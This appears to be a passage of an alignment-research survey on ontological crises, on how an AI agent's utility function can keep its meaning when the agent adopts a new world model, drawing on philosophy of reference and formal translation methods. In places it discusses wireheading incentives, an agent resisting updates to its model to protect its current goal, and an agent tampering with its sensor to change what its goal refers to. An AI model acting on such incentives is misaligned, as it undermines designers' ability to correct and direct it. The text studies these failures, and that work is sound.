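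Defining utility over states of the world removes the incentive for self-delusion only if the utility function ignores the delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides the state of the world into an inner state and a delusion that alters what the agent observes. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself. But a function over complete states can also score the observed reward, and it then assigns maximum utility to any state in which the delusion fixes that reward at 1.

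The model also has to contain the right information. A model that an agent trains to predict percepts need not track anything that will never affect them. In the grid, the agent can remove the pictures from its lens and see the real diamonds again, so representing where they are helps the model predict future percepts. If a controller destroyed its only thermometer and nothing else it observed depended on the room's temperature, its model might stop representing that temperature.

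Hibbard's approach makes the utility function depend on a model that may change. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent has learned classical physics, and its utility function determines temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model, which may not refer to them at all.

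The utility function's code is unchanged, but its results now depend on details the designers may never have considered. Suppose the code goes through the model's list of atoms, averages their kinetic energy and converts the average into degrees. If the list is empty, the program may stop with an error. If the programmers made it return zero energy for an empty list, the room appears to be at absolute zero, −273 degrees, in every possible future. With a target of 20, every step then scores −293 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Alternatively, the new model might use the label "atom" for something else, which the agent would then regulate.

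De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. It can happen without a discovery about physics. An agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent the things it values long before it discovers what they are made of, according to *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky founded.

### Three accounts of reference

If the new model has no entry for atoms, someone has to decide which part of it, if any, counts as the old "temperature". Philosophers have debated a similar question about scientific terms, because scientists often keep a word when they replace the theory behind it.

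On a descriptive account, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. "Water" would refer to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain. An agent could apply this account by running the same program on each new model to search for something with the right structure. Arbital gives the example of a program that identifies carbon in diamond by looking for something made of six each of three smaller kinds of thing and bound to four others like itself in a tetrahedron.

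In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a causal account of reference, in which people introduce a term for something they are in contact with, and later speakers inherit the referent through a chain of use, even if their beliefs about it are wrong. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, points out that the account must explain how a name's reference can change even though the original naming can't. He adds that later encounters with the thing also tie the name to it. For an AI system, a causal definition of "diamond" might be "whatever caused the pictures of diamonds in the training data".

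On a third account, a term gets its meaning from its role in a theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*, Newton's laws of motion and laws about particular forces, such as gravity, together determine the meaning of "force". David Lewis made this account precise in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), using a method from Frank Ramsey. One writes out the theory, replaces the term with a variable, and lets the term refer to whatever makes the result true. If the theory changes, one can look for whatever plays the same role in the new theory.

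To apply the role account, we must decide which parts of the old theory define the role. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to settle which parts those are. If "temperature" is defined as the average energy of classical atoms, quantum physics implies that there is no such thing, but if it is defined as whatever evens out when hot and cold objects touch, temperature survives the change of theory.

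The accounts disagree most clearly in three well-known cases.

| Term | Fits the old description | Causally connected to the old term | Plays the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Nothing | Perhaps oxygen | Nothing exactly, but a fuel's capacity to burn comes close |
| Newtonian mass | Two quantities, each in part | Both quantities | Two quantities, each in part |
| "Water", as an Earth speaker uses it on Twin Earth | The local liquid too | Only the liquid on Earth | The local liquid too, unless the role includes its chemistry |

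### A term with no referent

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance they thought fuels contained. No such substance exists. Fuel burns by combining with oxygen from the air. Suppose these chemists had built an agent to protect a coal store from fire, with a utility function equal to the amount of phlogiston in the store.

On the descriptive account, nothing fits the description of phlogiston, so every possible store scores 0 and no action can raise the score. Critics of the causal account have argued that it makes "phlogiston" refer to oxygen, since oxygen was involved in all the fires whose cause people were trying to name. The agent would then pump oxygen into the coal store. A defender can reply that the naming failed because nobody was in contact with a substance of the intended kind, so the word refers to nothing, as on the descriptive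 account. But then the referent depends partly on a description, because the namers' beliefs about the substance determine whether the naming worked.

The role account gives the most useful result if one applies it loosely. Coal loses its capacity to combine with oxygen when it burns, so an agent that preserved this capacity would prevent fires. But nothing plays the role if it includes being a substance that escapes into the air.

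Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, uses the term "warrantless goals" for goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Giving up is the right response to that discovery, but not in the coal store example, because the chemists wanted phlogiston there to prevent fires, and that reason did not depend on phlogiston existing.

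### A term that splits in two

In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer and equals its momentum divided by its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass equals momentum divided by velocity and increases with speed. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about whether Newtonians meant proper mass or relativistic mass. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, their word "mass" partially referred to both.

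Suppose an agent has to maximise the mass of the metal in a warehouse. Metal with a proper mass of 100 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 125 kilograms when it moves at 60% of the speed of light. If the agent's utility function refers to proper mass, the agent should get more metal. If it refers to relativistic mass, the agent could also increase its utility by spinning the metal. The causal account doesn't determine which mass the function refers to, because everyone who weighed a piece of metal was in contact with both quantities. The agent's past behaviour doesn't determine it either, since the two are almost equal at everyday speeds.

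*The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* disputes that the reference of "mass" changed. It argues that in relativity an object's mass is a characteristic property with the same value in every frame of reference, which amounts to choosing proper mass. That is a good reading of "mass", but Arbital's example of an agent that makes diamonds shows that physics won't always favour one candidate referent. When the agent discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to deciding whether chimpanzees count as people for moral purposes, which nobody can settle just by learning more about their brains.

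In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat proposes that we say a term refers only if we can specify its referent within the range where the theory is accurate. This would discourage designers from defining a goal by what an old theory implies about extreme conditions, but it would not determine what an agent should do once it can create such conditions.

When several candidates fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the candidates. But the agent may have trouble identifying the programmers. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, the same problem recurs.

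### One program with two referents

Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans has a long, complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In Putnam's view, visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, then correct themselves when they discovered the chemistry. He concluded that two speakers can be in exactly the same psychological state and still refer to different things. According to notes from the University of Washington, the whole argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water.

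Suppose a factory on each planet builds the same agent and gives it the goal of keeping a reservoir full of water. The two agents have the same code, the same world model and the same percepts so far. If Putnam is right, their utility functions still have different referents. Comparing their programs or their behaviour on their home planets could not reveal this difference.

If someone now moves the agent from Earth to Twin Earth, it should fill the reservoir from the nearest lake on the descriptive account, but make or import H₂O on the causal account. The designers' preference would depend on what the water is for. XYZ is fine for a boating lake, but it may not be safe for people from Earth to drink. A function over percepts would avoid the question, since any liquid that looked right on camera would score the same.

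Putnam's account explains how people can discover they were wrong about what water is, but an agent that acts on the world can change what a causally defined term refers to. If "temperature" means whatever causes the thermometer readings, including future ones, the controller can change the referent by boxing in the thermometer. Later readings then tie the term to the air in the box, just as later encounters can tie a name to a new bearer on Devitt's account. Using only past readings would prevent this. Arbital accordingly lists as a research aim proving that an agent would treat the identity of what it values as a historical fact that its future choices cannot affect. Even then, the definition has to pick one of a past reading's several causes, which include the air, the thermometer and the electricity supply.

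### Rescuing a utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes a default rule that if something valuable, X, turns out to consist of Y, then Y should take X's place in the utility function. He imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should decide that the moving particles are the warmth and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than decide that real warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it.

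He presents this as advice about what to value, and does not claim that consistency requires it. An agent that has deleted its interest in warmth, and has no wish to get it back, is as consistent as one that values the motion of particles. A theorem about self-modification could therefore apply to both, since each may go on to preserve its current goal, but it cannot show that either goal is the one the agent had before the discovery.

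Yudkowsky makes an exception for theories built on factual mistakes. People once thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed that caloric made warmth good should return to their original feeling about warmth and attach it to the motion of particles, rather than search for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity. The same method would help in the coal store if the agent could go back from phlogiston to the aim of preventing fires. People can return to feelings that are older than their theories, but an agent whose whole goal is a line of code about phlogiston has no earlier aim, so its designers would have to give it that one as well.

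The rule is also less definite when a term splits. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, they might keep valuing both or change their minds about one. Yudkowsky leaves this open.

### Agents that never change their ontology

De Blanc and Yudkowsky write about agents that replace one model with another. An agent that only updates a fixed prior never does this. Its prior assigns probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses, and new evidence only shifts probability among them. If the designers define the prior and the utility function in terms of the same objects, every hypothesis the agent considers contains those objects. Its utility function therefore always applies, and on this view there is no crisis to resolve.

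Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, an agent with vast computing power that can represent only universes made of classical atoms. Its utility function measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the agent cannot adopt quantum physics. The simplest explanation it can represent is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer.

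Arbital points out that AIXI-atomic would act in exactly the same way if it believed in quantum universes but gave them all the same utility. Suppose such an agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, which has utility 0 however much diamond it contains, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the atomic universe with the computer. Making a tonne of diamond in the quantum universe adds nothing to its expected utility, while an action that would produce one gram in the atomic universe adds the equivalent of 0.001 grams, so the agent chooses the gram.

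The objection is therefore right that an agent with a fixed ontology keeps a well-defined utility function, with the same code and the same values for every input. De Blanc's crisis arises only if something replaces the model, as can happen in a system that learns its own representations. But Yudkowsky's concern still applies to this agent, because its function still isn't about the diamonds the designers had in mind. Keeping the ontology fixed may even make the failure harder to notice, since no part of the program stops working.

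A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the problem arises only because the example defines a goal by writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it, which nobody should do. An agent that learned from its percepts what "programmer" means could use the same process to work out what the word means under a new physical theory. This is a good reason to expect many changes of model to cause no trouble. It helps less with a term like "mass", because the examples the agent learned from would fit both of the new quantities.

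### When the code has to change

A small change in how a model represents beliefs can reverse a goal. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that express the same belief differently. If an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, one model represents that belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose state 1 is "the room is warm enough", state 2 is "the room is too cold", and the controller's utility is the first of the two numbers. In the original model, a room that is almost certainly warm enough scores 0.9. If retraining swaps the order of the numbers, the same room scores 0.1, and a room that is almost certainly too cold scores 0.9. If the code stayed the same, the controller would now try to keep the room cold. To keep the utility function about warmth, someone has to change the code to read the second number.

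In that case, changing the code keeps the controller's behaviour the same, but preserving the referent can require changing the behaviour too. Suppose the thermometer hangs beside a lamp that makes it read 3 degrees too high. The controller's old model represented the room by a single number, the thermometer reading, and the controller aimed for 20. Its new model includes the lamp and the air molecules, and puts the air at 17 degrees when the thermometer reads 20. The new model has no single number for the old code to use, so the utility function needs a formula that calculates temperature from the molecules. If the function was always about the air, the controller should now heat the room until the thermometer reads 23, because behaving as before would leave the room at 17.

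If the function was about the reading, the controller should still aim for a reading of 20. The old code and behaviour are compatible with both answers, because the old model did not distinguish the air from the reading. The test of function identity doesn't help either, because the old function takes one number and the new one takes a description of every molecule in the room. Comparing their values requires first translating between the models, and de Blanc proposes a method for this.

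Requiring the code to stay the same can even give an agent a reason not to learn. If the controller foresees that retraining will reverse its two numbers, it can predict that its later self will make the room cold, which is bad by its present function and model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent with a fixed reward function may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model if it takes such effects into account. An agent that ignores these effects when planning has no such incentive, but it won't prevent the reversal. An agent that takes them into account can accept a new predictive model without losing its objective if every model update comes with a matching update to the reward function.

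## Carrying a utility function over to a new world model

Once someone has decided how the states of a new world model correspond to those of the old one, the matching utility function follows automatically. Let *U* give a number to each old state, and let φ be a map from new states to old ones. To score a new state, one finds its old counterpart and looks up the old score:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = (U \circ \varphi)(s) = U(\varphi(s))$$

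The hard part is choosing φ. For the controller whose thermometer hangs beside a lamp, φ must map arrangements of molecules to a single number, which could be the air temperature or the thermometer reading.

*Technical model refinement formalism*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the same construction but starts with a map that covers only the new situations with a clear counterpart in the old model. Someone then has to extend the map to the rest. If no single extension is the natural one, the reward function "splinters", in the post's terms.

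### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc proposed a way to calculate φ for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a percept. The transition and the percept can both be random, so a model consists of a table of transition probabilities *Tˣ* for each action *x*, and a table *A* that gives the probability of each percept in each state. The old model has tables *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀, and the new one has *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁. Actions and percepts belong to the agent's body and are the same in both models.

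The map φ can be uncertain. It gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state, and the translated utility is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc sets three requirements:

1. φ depends only on the structure of the two models, and the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ is an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves the structure.
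3. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

The second requirement is a special case of the third, which matters because two good models of the same world should resemble each other. The second may have little use by itself, since nobody needs to replace a model with an identical one.

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc also fits a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. One can then predict the result of an action in the new model by a detour: translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the detour gives nearly the same answer as the new model. The reverse detour should work too, and each model should predict the other's percepts:

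$$\varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi \approx T_1^x \qquad \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1} \approx T_0^x \qquad A_0\varphi \approx A_1 \qquad A_1\varphi^{-1} \approx A_0$$

Computer scientists call this kind of mutual simulation bisimulation. The size of each mismatch is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

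If the model makes a result certain and the detour gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits. The procedure chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total over all states:

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

(The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which does not fit the dimensions of the tables. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

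### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the best φ after ten runs was this:

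| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original utility is 1 at old cell 4 and 0 at the other cells. Only new cell 5 corresponds to old cell 4, so the translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent keeps standing at the right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible result.

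This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. A utility function over percepts would not have needed translation after the discovery.

A goal involving an inner cell is harder to carry over. Suppose the goal was to stand on old cell 3. New cell 4 now scores 1, the new middle cell scores 0.503 × 0 + 0.496 × 1 = 0.496, and the others score 0, so the agent walks to cell 4. But old cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end, and those are now different cells. If the designers chose it because there is a power socket at the third cell from the left, the agent will wait one cell too far to the right. Neither model includes the socket, so comparing the models could not have prevented this.

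The score of 0.496 is also strange because it makes the agent almost indifferent between standing on the middle cell and tossing a coin between cell 4 and an end cell. That would be reasonable if the agent didn't know where it was, but it knows exactly where it is, and only the meaning of its goal is unclear. Suppose the old scores were −10 for cell 2, where a pipe leaks, and +10 for cell 3. The middle cell would score −0.07, so the agent would treat it as neutral even if the pipe leaks there too. A map without probabilities would have to match the middle cell with either old cell 2 or old cell 3. Both choices give the same translation of the right-end goal, but they give different translations of the inner-cell goal.

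The fit around the middle is poor even as a simulation. In the new model, a step to the right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. The detour through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36%, a mismatch of about 1.5 bits, and the right end about 50%. No choice of maps could remove the mismatch entirely, because walking the corridor takes a different number of steps in each model.

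De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't specify what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, or when states are continuous. An agent might also end up with a different goal merely because the search stopped at a local optimum.

### Two rooms with the same description

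The requirement to ignore names causes trouble even for a perfect search. Suppose a robot's model has two states, room A and room B, and the robot can stay or switch rooms. The rooms look alike, and in both a lamp flickers in 1% of time steps. The designers want the robot to guard an archive in room A, so they give room A a score of 1 and room B a score of 0. The model doesn't include the archive. Swapping the two states throughout the model would leave every prediction unchanged.

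The robot then adopts a more accurate model, in which the lamp flickers on 0.5% of steps in one room and 1.5% in the other. Over time it can tell the steady room from the flickering one. The procedure can match room A with either of them. Both maps reproduce the robot's movements exactly and leave the same total mismatch in the flicker rates, less than 0.01 bits, but only one sends the robot to the archive.

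A neutral map would treat each new room as half A and half B. Its total mismatch is about 8 bits, because the detour would erase the information about which room the robot is in. The search will therefore normally end at one of the two definite maps, and its random starting point will determine which.

The tie is exact whatever the new model contains. Let σ swap the two old states. Since the swap changes no prediction, σ⁻¹*T*₀ˣσ = *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀σ = *A*₀. Replacing φ with σφ, and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹σ⁻¹, then leaves every term of the sum unchanged. The same holds for any method that uses only the models' structure, so no such method can determine which of two interchangeable states a goal was about.

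Philosophers have used similar swaps to argue that reference in general is indeterminate. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam took an arbitrary rearrangement of the objects in the world, reinterpreted each name as referring to the object that takes the place of its usual referent, and adjusted every predicate to match. Every true sentence stays true, so the truth of our sentences cannot settle what our words refer to.

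Putnam's argument works for any language because it reinterprets all the words at once, whereas the two-room argument needs a real symmetry. In de Blanc's models, actions and percepts keep their meaning, so swapping only the two inner cells of the old corridor would give false predictions about what happens when the agent moves right. A common reply to Putnam is that our causal contact with things determines what we refer to. This reply doesn't distinguish the two rooms, because the old model describes the robot's contact with them in exactly the same way. The designers would have to add a fact about the robot's history, such as that it was in room A when they switched it on, but de Blanc's models have no starting state to record this.

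### Asking people

Feedback can settle some of these ties. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how an AI system could learn a person's values when the two describe the world in different terms. In their model, a person's ontology λ assigns to each course of events ξ a list of feature strengths, and the person values each feature at a fixed rate. If *R* is the list of rates, the value of ξ is the sum ⟨λ(ξ), *R*⟩. Suppose the system has its own features, λ̂(ξ), and a linear map Ψ turns them into the person's. Then

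$$\langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \hat\lambda(\xi), \Psi^{\top}R\rangle$$

so Ψᵀ*R* gives the correct rates for the system's own features. For example, if a person values each warm room at 3 points and the system counts warm bedrooms and warm offices separately, Ψ adds the two counts, and each kind of room gets a rate of 3.

Lang and Forré prove that the system can recover the person's values from feedback without knowing Ψ if a suitable Ψ exists, if the same Ψ also translates what the person believes about each observation, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the system's own terms. In one of their examples, a child's scores for four stories are enough to work out how much the child values rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. In another, a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in one code sample and sees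 none in the others, so the feedback is compatible with a function that rewards security flaws.

Anyone who can see the archive could settle the robot's goal by scoring it once in either room. This works only if the robot does not first modify itself in a way that makes it ignore the score, and Lang and Forré do not consider self-modification.

### Natural latents

Other recent work looks for concepts that are certain to have a counterpart in a new model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies latent variables, the quantities a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Two models can make identical predictions with very different latent variables, a problem Wentworth and Lorell associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They ask when an old latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new ones.

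Their theorem concerns two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and has three conditions:

1. Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for *X*₁ and *X*₂ together.
2. Mediation: in each model, the latent variable explains everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known.
3. Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out the old latent variable, and so is *X*₂ alone.

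A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is at least approximately a natural latent for two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either portion reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives no further information about the other.

If the conditions hold, there is a function *f* such that

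$$\Lambda_{\text{old}} = f(\Lambda_{\text{new}})$$

where Λ stands for the latent variable in each model. Everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through Λ_new, by mediation. The value of Λ_old is something they have in common, because each of them reveals it. So Λ_new must reveal it too.

Redundancy is also necessary. A new model could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent variable, since each trivially explains whatever it shares with the other. If Λ_old has to be a function of every latent variable a new model might use, it has to be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

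For a utility function that depends only on Λ_old, *f* takes the place of φ, and the translated function is *U* ∘ *f*. The ambiguity of the two rooms cannot arise, because the value of Λ_old can be inferred from the observations, which both models share. The robot's room fails the redundancy condition because, in the old model, observing the lamp gave no information about whether the robot was in A or B.

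#### How large the error can be

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the divergence between the new model and one in which mediation holds exactly, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ_old, in bits, that remains after observing only one of the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{old}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{new}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

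The left side is the uncertainty about the old variable that remains for someone who knows the new one.

In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, mostly from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. Someone who knew the bias would guess that majority wrongly at most 6% of the time.

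An average error like this can be misleading for a utility function. A translation might be wrong in one case in a thousand, but that case could be a state with a utility of minus a million. An agent that maximises the translated function may also seek out the cases where the translation gives too high a score, as the heating controller did with temperatures above 60 degrees. The theorem addresses neither problem, because it measures uncertainty in bits and doesn't account for how much each mistake matters.

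#### Whether goals use natural latents

The theorem applies to a goal only if the goal's terms refer to natural latents. "The temperature of the room" qualifies while the air is well mixed. When warm air collects under the ceiling, the air there and the air near the floor no longer indicate the same temperature, so the term fails the redundancy condition for a natural latent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in the case where the controller's old and new models lead to different actions.

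The corridor fails the agreement condition because the two models predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. De Blanc's procedure can compare models that disagree, but it has no guarantee.

The old model's "amount of phlogiston" can carry over to the new chemistry even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Either of two lumps of coal from the same heap can show how readily the heap burns, whatever theory explains the burning. If the "amount of phlogiston" tracked how readily the heap burns, and the old theory correctly predicted how both lumps would burn, then the new chemistry determines the value of that quantity, and the agent guarding the coal store could go on preserving the coal.

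Some evidence suggests that shared concepts are common. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already identified most of the things a word could mean. They also note that different neural networks often arrive at similar internal representations. They do not try to show that the terms people would most want in a goal, such as harm or consent, are natural latents. Even when a suitable *f* exists, someone still has to find it.

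### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends this kind of guarantee to whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. The clerks keep information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched for every set of questions. If notebooks for two different questions contain the same material, a clerk answering both must fetch it twice, so shared material should have its own notebook.

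In the mathematical version, the questions are "given variables", the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of text is measured as entropy in bits. No system can answer a set of questions using fewer bits than their joint entropy. A perfect condensation is a system that uses exactly that many bits for every set of questions.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen independently from that topic's two words ("cat" and "dog", or "hammer" and "saw"). Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits. Storing the topic once, with 1 bit for each word, reduces this to 3 bits, which is the joint entropy of the two words.

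According to Eisenstat's main theorem, if two systems are perfect condensations of the same given variables, each concept in one, together with all the concepts that contribute to at least the same variables, is a function of the corresponding group in the other. Single concepts need not match in this way. For example, one perfect condensation might store the bit for the first word as "cat or hammer" against "dog or saw", and another as "cat or saw" against "dog or hammer". The second bit alone gives no information about the first, but the second bit and the topic (animals or tools) together determine it. A goal that depended on the first bit would therefore have to be translated using both the topic and the second bit.

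Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. They also describe Eisenstat's version for imperfect condensations, which puts an upper limit on the uncertainty left after translating one system into another. The limit grows with the dependence between concepts that should be independent. Some of the information may be in neighbouring concepts, so the translation may have to use those too.

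Demski notes that a good condensation doesn't always exist, even approximately. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) writes that he would like less artificial examples and a better understanding of how widely the theorems apply. One difficulty is concepts of similar scale, such as the shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches. In such cases the best available result may be that a few concepts in one system determine each concept in the other, without a one-to-one match. A goal about the tree could still carry over, but its new version would combine several concepts. Kirchner used the theory's score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two high-scoring systems agree.

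Demski (2026) points out in *Condensation & Relevance* that both theories assume the two models already share a few variables. These variables need not be directly observable. Neither theory protects a goal about something, such as the archive, that the old model never connected to a shared variable.

### Trust when the ontology changes

Nobody appears to have published a theorem about an agent that both modifies itself and changes its ontology. The self-modification theorems assume a fixed set of possible percepts or world states, and the translation theorems compare two models but don't cover whether an agent would choose to adopt either.

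A combined theorem would need a property that holds across a long chain of models. If each translation starts from the previous one, the errors can add up. At 0.12 bits per translation, ten changes of model could leave 1.2 bits of uncertainty, more than enough to lose the answer to a yes-or-no question. With natural latents, the agent could instead translate directly from the original model each time, because the guarantee covers every new model that meets the conditions. The limit on the error would then be the same for the thousandth model as for the second, as long as every model agreed with the original about *X*₁ and *X*₂ and explained equally well what the two have in common.

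This would show only that a good translation exists at each step. The agent would also need a reason to use it. The usual reason is that using it scores best by the agent's present utility function, but that depends on a forecast. As Hibbard observed, an agent can't use a less accurate model to judge a more accurate one. If the old model doesn't contain the states that its successor will represent, the agent has no direct way to calculate how much utility a bad translation would lose.

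De Blanc suggests avoiding the problem by having the programmers specify the utility function for one ontology and translate it automatically into every other ontology in a large family before they switch the agent on. The agent starts with probabilities for all the models in the family, so its history determines how likely each state of each model is, and therefore the expected score. That makes utility a fixed function of the history, which is what Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires. But the family must include every ontology the agent will use, and the agent would protect any mistakes in the translations along with the rest of its utility function.

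An updateless agent depends even more on a fixed starting point. It pays Omega in counterfactual mugging because its prior already includes the coin. Suppose Omega's offer depends on whether a diamond contains carbon-14, but the agent's prior describes atoms without neutrons. The prior doesn't assign a probability to that event, so the agent can't use it to rank the policies of paying and refusing. This might be repaired by storing a prior alongside the agent's current beliefs and extending it when the agent acquires new concepts. The agent could then evaluate the offer, although its earlier self could not have. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues would not cover this agent as they stand, because they rely on calculating all expected utilities from one unchanging prior.

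People face the same problem when they decide whether to trust an AI system whose concepts are unfamiliar to them. In a MATS profile, Demski proposes to study it by modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, then asking when one should trust the other. Both inductors would update on what they learn, so neither would have to judge everything by its original prior.
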